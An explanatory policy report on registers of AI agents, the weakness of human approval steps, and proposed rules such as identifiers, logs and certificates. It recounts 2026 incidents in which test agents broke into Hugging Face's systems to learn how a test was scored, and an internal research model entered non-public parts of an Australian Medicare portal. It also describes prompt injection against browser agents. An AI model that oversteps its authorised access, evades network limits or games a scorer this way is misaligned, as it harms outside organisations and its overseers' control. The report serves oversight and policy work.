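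Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use erodes skill. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. They also cite research on professionals who lose skills, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of the experiments described here can confirm this, because none followed people for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, so a real loss of skill would probably weaken oversight. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others, and participants improved within the session. However, one of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their own coding skills were getting "rusty".

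Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible final step, a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less careful. No study described here looked at training, but the trace experiment showed that a display can raise people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them find the errors, so approval can become a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

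Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Participants in the programming experiment improved in the second round, which gives the objection some support. But they improved after researchers told them what they had missed, and at work nobody points out a missed defect until it causes trouble.

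Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools and clearer traces necessary but not sufficient to solve the problem. The trace experiment supports this view so far, though a different design might do better. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such models and current rules require oversight.

There is therefore good evidence that people supervise agents poorly in many current set-ups, but only weak evidence that they are getting worse at it. The teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues are a partial exception to the paper's criticism of current practice, because many of them have experts check the work at a defined point instead of leaving an ordinary user to approve a stream of requests. Nobody has published how many errors those experts catch.

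Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers notice. The furniture wholesaler could slip ten false claims into a week's refund requests, and if its clerk approved eight of them, the approval step would be offering little protection. Other proposals include having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and rewarding careful checks instead of speed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

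### What an approval or trace field can tell a reader

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides effective oversight into four components. The primer draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, according to the Social Science Research Council. The Index has information relevant to each component, but only about the product.

| Component of oversight | Closest information in the Index | What it leaves open |
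|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system can and can't do | Published tests and evaluations | Whether the user knows and understands them |
| Seeing what it does | Execution monitoring | Whether anyone reads the trace, and whether the trace is accurate |
| Controlling it | User approval | Whether the approver can recognise a bad request |
| Intervening in time | Emergency stop | Whether anyone notices the problem soon enough |

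These fields are more informative when a control is missing than when it is present. If annotators have confirmed that an agent has no approval step, a buyer knows that nobody can refuse an individual action within the product, whereas a recorded approval step shows only that refusal is possible. A missing trace likewise makes it much harder to reconstruct what went wrong, but the aquarium study shows that people can accept a wrong answer even with a detailed trace in front of them.

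An inventory could also record "approval required" for two agents that put their users in very different positions. One might ask a clerk to approve three refunds a day and show her the order, the photo of the damage and the shop's earlier claims. The other might ask a clerk 200 times a day and show only the amount. Data & Society warns that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, so users risk becoming "liability sponges". The second clerk would be in that position, with her name on every refund but no realistic chance of spotting the false ones.

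## What incidents in 2026 show about agents outside the inventories

The Index also records incidents, and 8 of its 30 products have a known incident or a reported security concern: Claude Code, Google Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Perplexity Comet and ServiceNow's agents.

The incidents involve two of the five browser agents in the Index (Neon and Comet), three of the 12 chat products and three of the 13 enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues write that the incidents are concentrated in browser agents and relate to prompt injection. Browser agents do have the highest share of the three types, but with one case fewer they would have the lowest.

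The field also combines events that differ greatly in seriousness. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that certain links could extract data from services the user had connected. The researchers demonstrated weaknesses, which is less serious than a theft from a customer.

In the best-documented cases of 2026, agents entered other organisations' systems while working on tasks from their own developers. The agents were not products on sale. No outsider had tricked them, so these were not cases of prompt injection.

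### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

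Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first written that they were after the test's solutions. The agents could already produce correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

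METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the reading, though they say the agents are often unreliable. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline. Testing resumed two days later, before the managers responsible for the response understood what the agents' messages meant.

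Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had detected the intrusion and that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

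### The Australian Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case had a much more ordinary task. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and then entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

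Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, during a review of earlier runs that began after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the case nine days after the email.

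Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He criticised the late notice and said the investigation would also look at why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

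Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still maintains that the model did not access individual patients' records. Kwon told the hearing that it would have been better to give notice with partial information. Services Australia could have started closing the gap in August without knowing exactly which files the model had read.

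The same statement describes activity at three other Australian agencies, and the cases differ in severity. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get around access controls failed and the downloaded material appears to have been public, so calling all four cases break-ins would be an exaggeration.

### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

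Google's case is much less well documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, though some of Anthropic's evaluations may have been earlier.

OpenAI also had incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said these were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

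| Case | Agent | Setting | Would the Index's criteria admit it? | Who noticed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal security test | No | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 to 5 days until Hugging Face announced it, 8 to 10 until OpenAI did |
| Medicare portal | Experimental research model | Internal training and evaluation | No | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency, 97 until the public knew |
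| Anthropic's three organisations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Security tests | No | Unclear | Up to about four months |
| Google's three companies | Gemini | Security test | No | Unclear | Less than five months |

### Why the Index would have left them out

The agents in these cases could probably have met the Index's agency and impact criteria. They fail because the Index admits only public products.

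A released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol can also power a product that qualifies for an inventory, but the product's entry would describe a different set-up from the one in the ExploitGym runs. Those runs lacked ChatGPT's usual instructions, its classifiers for dangerous requests and the automatic review of actions. OpenAI had left out such safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI measured this itself, and some risk remains, but the result is a good reason not to treat the Hugging Face attack as typical of what ChatGPT does for customers.

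The exclusion matters because the organisations whose systems the agents entered had no part in the tests. Even an accurate index of public products can omit an agent that affects outsiders before any customer can buy it. A list organised by event has fewer such gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, includes the Medicare case even though the agent had no product name, but it can only list incidents that somebody has made public.

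### Why the cases say nothing about rates

The public learned of these cases in different ways. Hugging Face's own security team detected the intrusion there. Services Australia noticed nothing, and OpenAI found that case while looking through old logs for another reason. In a third case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

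Cases like these are a selected sample. Large AI companies keep detailed logs of their tests and were under pressure to search them after July. If the furniture wholesaler's refund agent paid 40 false claims, the wholesaler might never notice, and it would have little reason to tell anyone if it did. The lack of comparable reports about customers' agents is therefore weak evidence that those agents are safer.

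There is also no usable denominator for calculating how often such incidents occur. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended, and its review covers billions of training and evaluation runs. Dividing the first figure by the second would be meaningless because the review is unfinished, one organisation may have been affected by many runs, and many runs were never meant to have internet access. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked questions that would help: how often in the past year an internally deployed model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those cases the company disclosed to anyone.

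Even where the total number of agents is known, the figures come from unusual conditions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the roughly 700 that attacked were a small minority. But ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The figures therefore show how agents behaved on hacking tasks that may have had no solution, and most customers don't use agents for such tasks.

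### Would a register have helped?

Since the attack, METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A company could record all three before an incident in a register of its own agents, including those used only for tests. For the ExploitGym runs, correct entries would have looked roughly like this.

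| Field | Correct entry | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whoever was in charge of the test | Responders would have known whom to call on 27 June |
| Permissions | A login for an internal service, shared with many other runs | Someone might have asked for separate logins before June |
| Network access | Software packages only, no open internet | Nothing |
| Monitoring | No automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning | Someone might have asked to have it switched on |

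An owner's name would have been useful only if that person could recognise the danger and had the authority to stop the run. The responders traced the alert to the right test in June, so they lacked a decision about the run rather than a record of it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

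The permissions field might have helped against the takeover of the internal service, which began with the shared login. It would probably not have stopped the agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had removed that login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, less than a week before the break-in.

Network access is the clearest example of a correct register entry that would have changed nothing. OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access and believed the restriction worked. Recording the intended limit in a register doesn't show whether it works, which requires a test. The Medicare agent, by contrast, was supposed to consult public websites. A reviewer would have seen a research agent with web access and a question about skin medicines, and would have had little reason to object.

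Monitoring is the most promising inventory field. OpenAI used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during many training runs, but not during these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the June alert shows that a warning can reach a person and still have no effect. Even so, a reviewer who sees an empty monitoring field for a test of hacking skills can act before the test begins. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

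A register could also have shortened the search afterwards. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. If it had kept a searchable record of which runs contacted which outside systems, it might have found the Medicare case before August. Services Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it, because the organisations that an agent affects cannot see an internal register.

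## How inventories could support rules for agents

Services Australia found out about OpenAI's agent because OpenAI decided to write to it. A rule could give regulators and affected organisations this kind of information without leaving the decision to the company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "visibility" for information about who uses agents, where, why and how. The paper includes agents that a company runs only for itself, like those in OpenAI's tests.

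### Five uses for a regulator

An inventory could help a regulator identify who is responsible for an agent, set duties, choose whom to audit, trace an agent after it causes harm, and measure change over time. Each use needs different fields, and existing inventories hold only some of them.

| Use | Fields needed | What existing inventories hold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who is responsible | Developer, model supplier, organisation using the agent, named owner | Developer and models in the Index, owner in some company registers |
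| Setting duties | Settings in use, permissions, access to sensitive data, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions | Range of settings in the Index, permissions in Oracle's registry, no documented field for undoing actions |
| Directing audits | Number of consequential actions, test results, how often reviewers refuse a request | Published tests in the Index, tool calls in Oracle's registry, no documented field for refusals |
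| Tracing an agent after harm | Unique identifier, model and tools on the day, log of actions | Tool calls in Oracle's registry for agents on its own platform |
| Measuring change | The same fields and selection criteria at each date | One dated baseline, the 2025 edition of the Index |

Responsibility is hard to establish because several companies contribute to one agent. Suppose a shop complains to a consumer authority that the furniture wholesaler's refund agent sent the shop's money to someone else. The authority can learn from the Index that HubSpot makes Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI's models. The wholesaler's register, if it has one, may name the employee in charge. No shared reference connects the two records, so the authority would have to ask each company in turn.

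Duties could depend on what an agent can do as well as on its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the two. The severity of a mistake depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The likelihood of a mistake rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the amount of untrusted content the agent reads. Most of these factors vary between customers, so rules based on them need registers of deployments. A regulator that relied on the Index's L5 rating for Breeze would treat every Breeze customer alike, including those who approve each refund.

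One of the guide's case studies shows how a company can apply such factors. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, sorted its internal IT requests by three criteria: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

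The first group shows why the classification matters. It includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible, but if the wrong person gets access, withdrawing it doesn't take back the information they have already read. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, so the person who wants the access may also be the one who approves it. A reviewer checks a sample of these decisions only every two weeks. To see that users may be approving their own access, a regulator would need an inventory that records who approves an action, not just that approval is required.

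Inspectors need a way to choose which of thousands of companies to audit. They could start with developers that have empty cells in the Index, but this would lead them to the companies that publish least, which may not have the riskiest agents. Evidence about the human reviewers would be more useful. IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the wholesaler's clerk approved 1,400 refunds in a week and spent two seconds on each, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

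To trace an agent that has caused harm, investigators need its register entry as it was on the day of the harm. An agent that paid the wrong shop in March may have a new model and different tools by June, so a register that stores only the current version would show them the wrong set-up. Oracle's logs might help them reconstruct the payment, but AWS's automatic detection would not, because it keeps the first version number it finds.

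Staufer and colleagues offer the Index as a baseline for measuring whether transparency improves. If a law required a stop control for agents that run on their own, researchers could use a later edition to check whether the four products without a documented one had added it. The comparison would work only if they kept the same criteria and followed the same products, and one of the products, ChatGPT Atlas, has already closed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally for collecting such data because it can help people judge whether a strategy for governing agents works.

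### Agent identifiers

Chan and colleagues examine three measures that could supply the missing information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The company that runs an agent as a service, such as HubSpot, would attach an identifier to some of the agent's outputs. The identifier could be a watermark in an image or a short header in a request to another company's software. Designers would have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved.

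A specific identifier could lead to further information about the agent: the tests and past incidents of the underlying system, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues call this an agent card, though it would hold much more than the AWS card of the same name. For a mistaken refund, it might work as follows:

1. HubSpot attaches an identifier to the agent's payment request, and the payment company stores it.
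2. The shop reports the missing money to a regulator.
3. The regulator gets the identifier from the payment company and looks up the agent card, which names the wholesaler, HubSpot and OpenAI.
4. The regulator asks HubSpot to investigate the agent or shut it down.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support such identifiers, partly so that people can tell which developer is accountable.

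An agent card that lists the user's name and goals would help an investigator, but few people would want every website to see it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that different parties could see different details. A bank might need to know whose money an agent is spending, while the recipient of an email might need to know only that an agent wrote it.

Security depends on how hard the identifier is to remove or forge. Users can remove some watermarks, and anyone could copy a plain header. Linking an identifier reliably to one agent would probably require cryptography, as in the signed web requests that ChatGPT Agent sends. Public cards could also help attackers, who could search them for agents with weak test results and access to payments.

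Enforcement is probably the hardest part, because some companies benefit when their agents pass for people. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If a shop blocks every identified agent, developers have a reason to leave the identifier off. A rule would therefore need penalties for hiding an agent and some protection for agents that identify themselves.

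Identifiers would have helped more in some of the 2026 incidents than in others. The Medicare agent had permission to use the web, so OpenAI could have attached an identifier to its requests. Services Australia might then have traced those requests in June, but only if it had noticed the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access, so their requests might not have carried an identifier that OpenAI adds to permitted traffic.

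### Monitoring and logs

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Chan and colleagues consider it best suited to clear rules, such as spending limits and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. For example, HubSpot's software could pause the refund agent after its thirtieth payment in a night until an employee allowed it to continue.

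Monitoring can also combine information from several agents. A price rise by one agent is unremarkable, but 20 competing agents whose prices move together may be colluding. A monitor can make such comparisons without storing what each agent wrote, which matters to businesses that don't want a supplier to keep their data.

Monitoring can't catch problems that nobody could recognise as they happen. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Each decision might look reasonable, with a bias visible only across hundreds of decisions or many companies. To find it, investigators would need activity logs, which are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs.

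The company that runs the agent and the company whose tool it uses could both keep logs. HubSpot would record the order of the agent's tool calls, and the payment company would record what happened to the money. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can build agents to record their own activities automatically, which could make their work easier to follow than a human employee's. The companies may need to keep the logs after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory.

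The refund agent's log would contain shops' addresses, emails and payment details. The wholesaler would have to protect this second copy of the data, and European data protection law may limit how long the wholesaler can keep it. Model providers have responded to such worries by offering business customers services without logging. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's version kept records for 72 hours, so an investigator who received a complaint a week later would have found the records already deleted.

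Records of agents may also reveal a lot about the people who use them. If someone's agent books her doctor's appointments, answers her messages and pays her bills, its log describes much of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that companies and governments could use such data for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because a few companies run so many of them. They suggest giving regulators summary statistics by default and identifiable records only for a compelling reason, perhaps with an independent person's approval. They also want the amount of data to depend on the risk. They present these measures as options for further research and don't call for introducing them immediately.

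People who run agents themselves can avoid much of this. According to Staufer and colleagues, seven of the 30 indexed agents have open-source software around the model. If a user connects such software to GPT or Claude, the model's provider can still see the requests, but no provider can monitor a user who runs a downloaded model instead. Cloud companies might notice someone running thousands of agents on rented computers, but they would be much less likely to notice one, and they couldn't see an agent on a private machine.

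A model's provider may see only fragments of an agent's activity, because it can't always link separate requests into one session. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to link requests while protecting privacy. Without such a method, a rule requiring providers to keep logs could produce records that nobody can assemble into the history of one agent.

### Autonomy certificates

A certificate could replace the descriptions in an inventory with the result of an independent test. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and the environment it works in. A developer would obtain one in four steps:

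1. It chooses a level and writes an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent will not exceed that level.
2. It submits the argument and a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit organisation or a private company.
3. The outside body runs its own tests. It then issues the certificate or asks for a better agent or a better argument.
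4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

The certificate becomes invalid when the agent's specifications or its environment change, because a new tool can create situations that nobody tested. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates. Renewals could still be a heavy burden, because users of agents that support MCP can add tools at any time, and Breeze selects its OpenAI model automatically. HubSpot could certify a template, but the wholesaler's connection to a payment tool would arguably create a new agent that needs its own certificate, which a small firm is unlikely to apply for.

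The test that Feng and colleagues propose for grading autonomy is also poorly suited to the certificate, because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well. A certificate has to guarantee that the agent will not act more independently than its level allows.

Certificates would intrude less on users' privacy than logs, because testers would examine the agent and not its users. The developer would take on a security risk, because it would have to give outsiders a working copy of the agent. Enforcement would still require identifiers or inspections to confirm that the agent in use is the one that passed the test.

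### What existing laws register

The main AI laws register or regulate categories other than agents. The EU AI Act requires providers of many high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database, and requires public bodies to register their use of such systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, such as recruitment or decisions about benefits. Once these rules apply, an agent that screens job applicants would probably need an entry, but the wholesaler's refund agent probably would not, even at L5.

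New York's RAISE Act places duties on large developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models. It may therefore cover the company that supplies an agent's model, but not a business that sets up the agent. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have the state enrol AI auditors. A list of these auditors could help a company find someone to test its agents, but wouldn't show which agents need testing.

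### Singapore's guide and NIST's project

Two governments have started work specifically on agents, and neither has made it binding. Singapore launched its framework in January and called it the first in the world to give businesses comprehensive guidance on using agents responsibly, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the May update drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on managing agents' identities.

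IMDA's framework cites Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, which the Index also uses, but reduces the scale's five levels to four forms of human involvement. The second form combines the collaborator, who can take over the agent's work, with the consultant, who can only pause it and ask for changes. In the last form, a person observes, and the organisation may audit the agent's actions afterwards. IMDA doesn't mention the emergency switch that Feng and colleagues require at L5, the observer level, so a law that referred to "observer" agents would have to specify whether they need such a switch.

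The framework also suggests recording how an approval step works, which would make inventories more informative. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people operate through chat apps, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or lose track of. The wholesaler could tell its agent to ask before paying more than €200, or it could have the payment system refuse larger sums without a clerk's consent. Both would count as "approval required", but only the second still works if the model ignores its instructions. IMDA advises organisations to test such limits before use by attempting actions that the agent should not be able to take.

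The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agents' identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to show companies how to identify their agents, restrict their access and link their actions to a person. They want to build on existing standards. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

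- The agent has an identity of its own, so the payment system can distinguish it from the employee who set it up.
- The employee gives it limited authority through OAuth, a standard for issuing digital access tokens. The token lets the agent pay refunds but not change a shop's bank details.
- The log names both the agent and the employee for whom it acted.
- When the employee leaves, the wholesaler uses another standard, SCIM, to withdraw the agent's identity from all connected systems.

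These steps would fill in the owner and permissions fields that many registers lack and keep them current. Much of the design is still undecided. Booth and colleagues ask which details belong in an agent's identity, whether these should change with each task, and how to restrict an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to link an action to the human who authorised it.

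The project would first cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would help the wholesaler manage its own agent, but would not help Services Australia recognise someone else's. The planned result is a practice guide, not a legal requirement. NIST (2026) accepted comments on the paper until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the NIST paper, is due to present the next steps on 10 November.

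### Should rules require disclosure or approval?

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. They found that most of the indexed agents lack public safety evaluations, ways of telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or verifiable identities. This supports compulsory disclosure, since companies had the chance to fill the gaps and few did, but it doesn't show that disclosure would make agents safer. Companies could respond with the perfunctory disclosures Casper and colleagues feared.

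Anthropic thinks it is too early for rules that prescribe how people interact with agents. For example, it expects that requiring users to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. It would prefer to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of rule. A law could require HubSpot to publish which actions need approval by default, whether customers can switch approval off and how they can stop an agent, without prescribing any of these settings. It could also require the wholesaler to record which settings it uses. Anthropic doesn't discuss compulsory disclosure in its recommendations, but it urges companies to invest in monitoring agents after release. That monitoring would produce much of the information a regulator would want.

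The disagreement returns when voluntary investment falls short, or when an action is serious enough that a regulator wants a person to approve it. Anthropic argues most clearly against requiring approval for every action. It leaves unclear whether it would accept a narrower rule, such as one for large payments. IMDA takes a middle position in its voluntary guide. It considers constant human oversight impractical at scale, but recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether approvers are still paying attention.

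Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question. It sells Claude Code, in which auto mode now replaces most human approvals by default, so a rule requiring approval of every action would make one of its main products slower and less attractive. Its evidence comes largely from programming. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the shift away from approvals may be slower or look different in other fields. It adds that Claude Code's default settings may have caused part of the shift.

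The independent experiments and interviews described earlier still support the narrower claim that an approval step guarantees little. But they give equally little support for replacing approval with monitoring, since the interviewed developers rarely watched their agents work.

Anthropic's standard would therefore need a test before a regulator could enforce it. One candidate is the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in August. A regulator could let the wholesaler choose whether to approve refunds one by one, watch them live or check them before the money leaves. It could then require the wholesaler to show that its staff catch most of the false claims planted among real ones. The wholesaler's register could record the date and result of the last test beside the agent's permissions. Somebody would have to decide what share of the false claims staff must catch, and nobody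 has published the data needed to set that threshold.

In a separate 2025 paper, Mitchell and other colleagues go further than either side. According to Anthropic's summary, they argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. One advantage of such a ban is that a regulator would not need to measure how attentive human supervisors are.

The reach of a ban on "fully autonomous" agents would depend on the definition. If the term meant L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the ban would cover a refund agent that pays up to €200 without asking, although its mistakes are small and the wholesaler could cap its total spending. If it meant the highest level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, at which a system performs all tasks without oversight, the ban would probably cover no product in the Index. A ban at L5 would also give developers an incentive to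 add a single approval request that users click through, which would reclassify the agent as L4 without changing its actions much.
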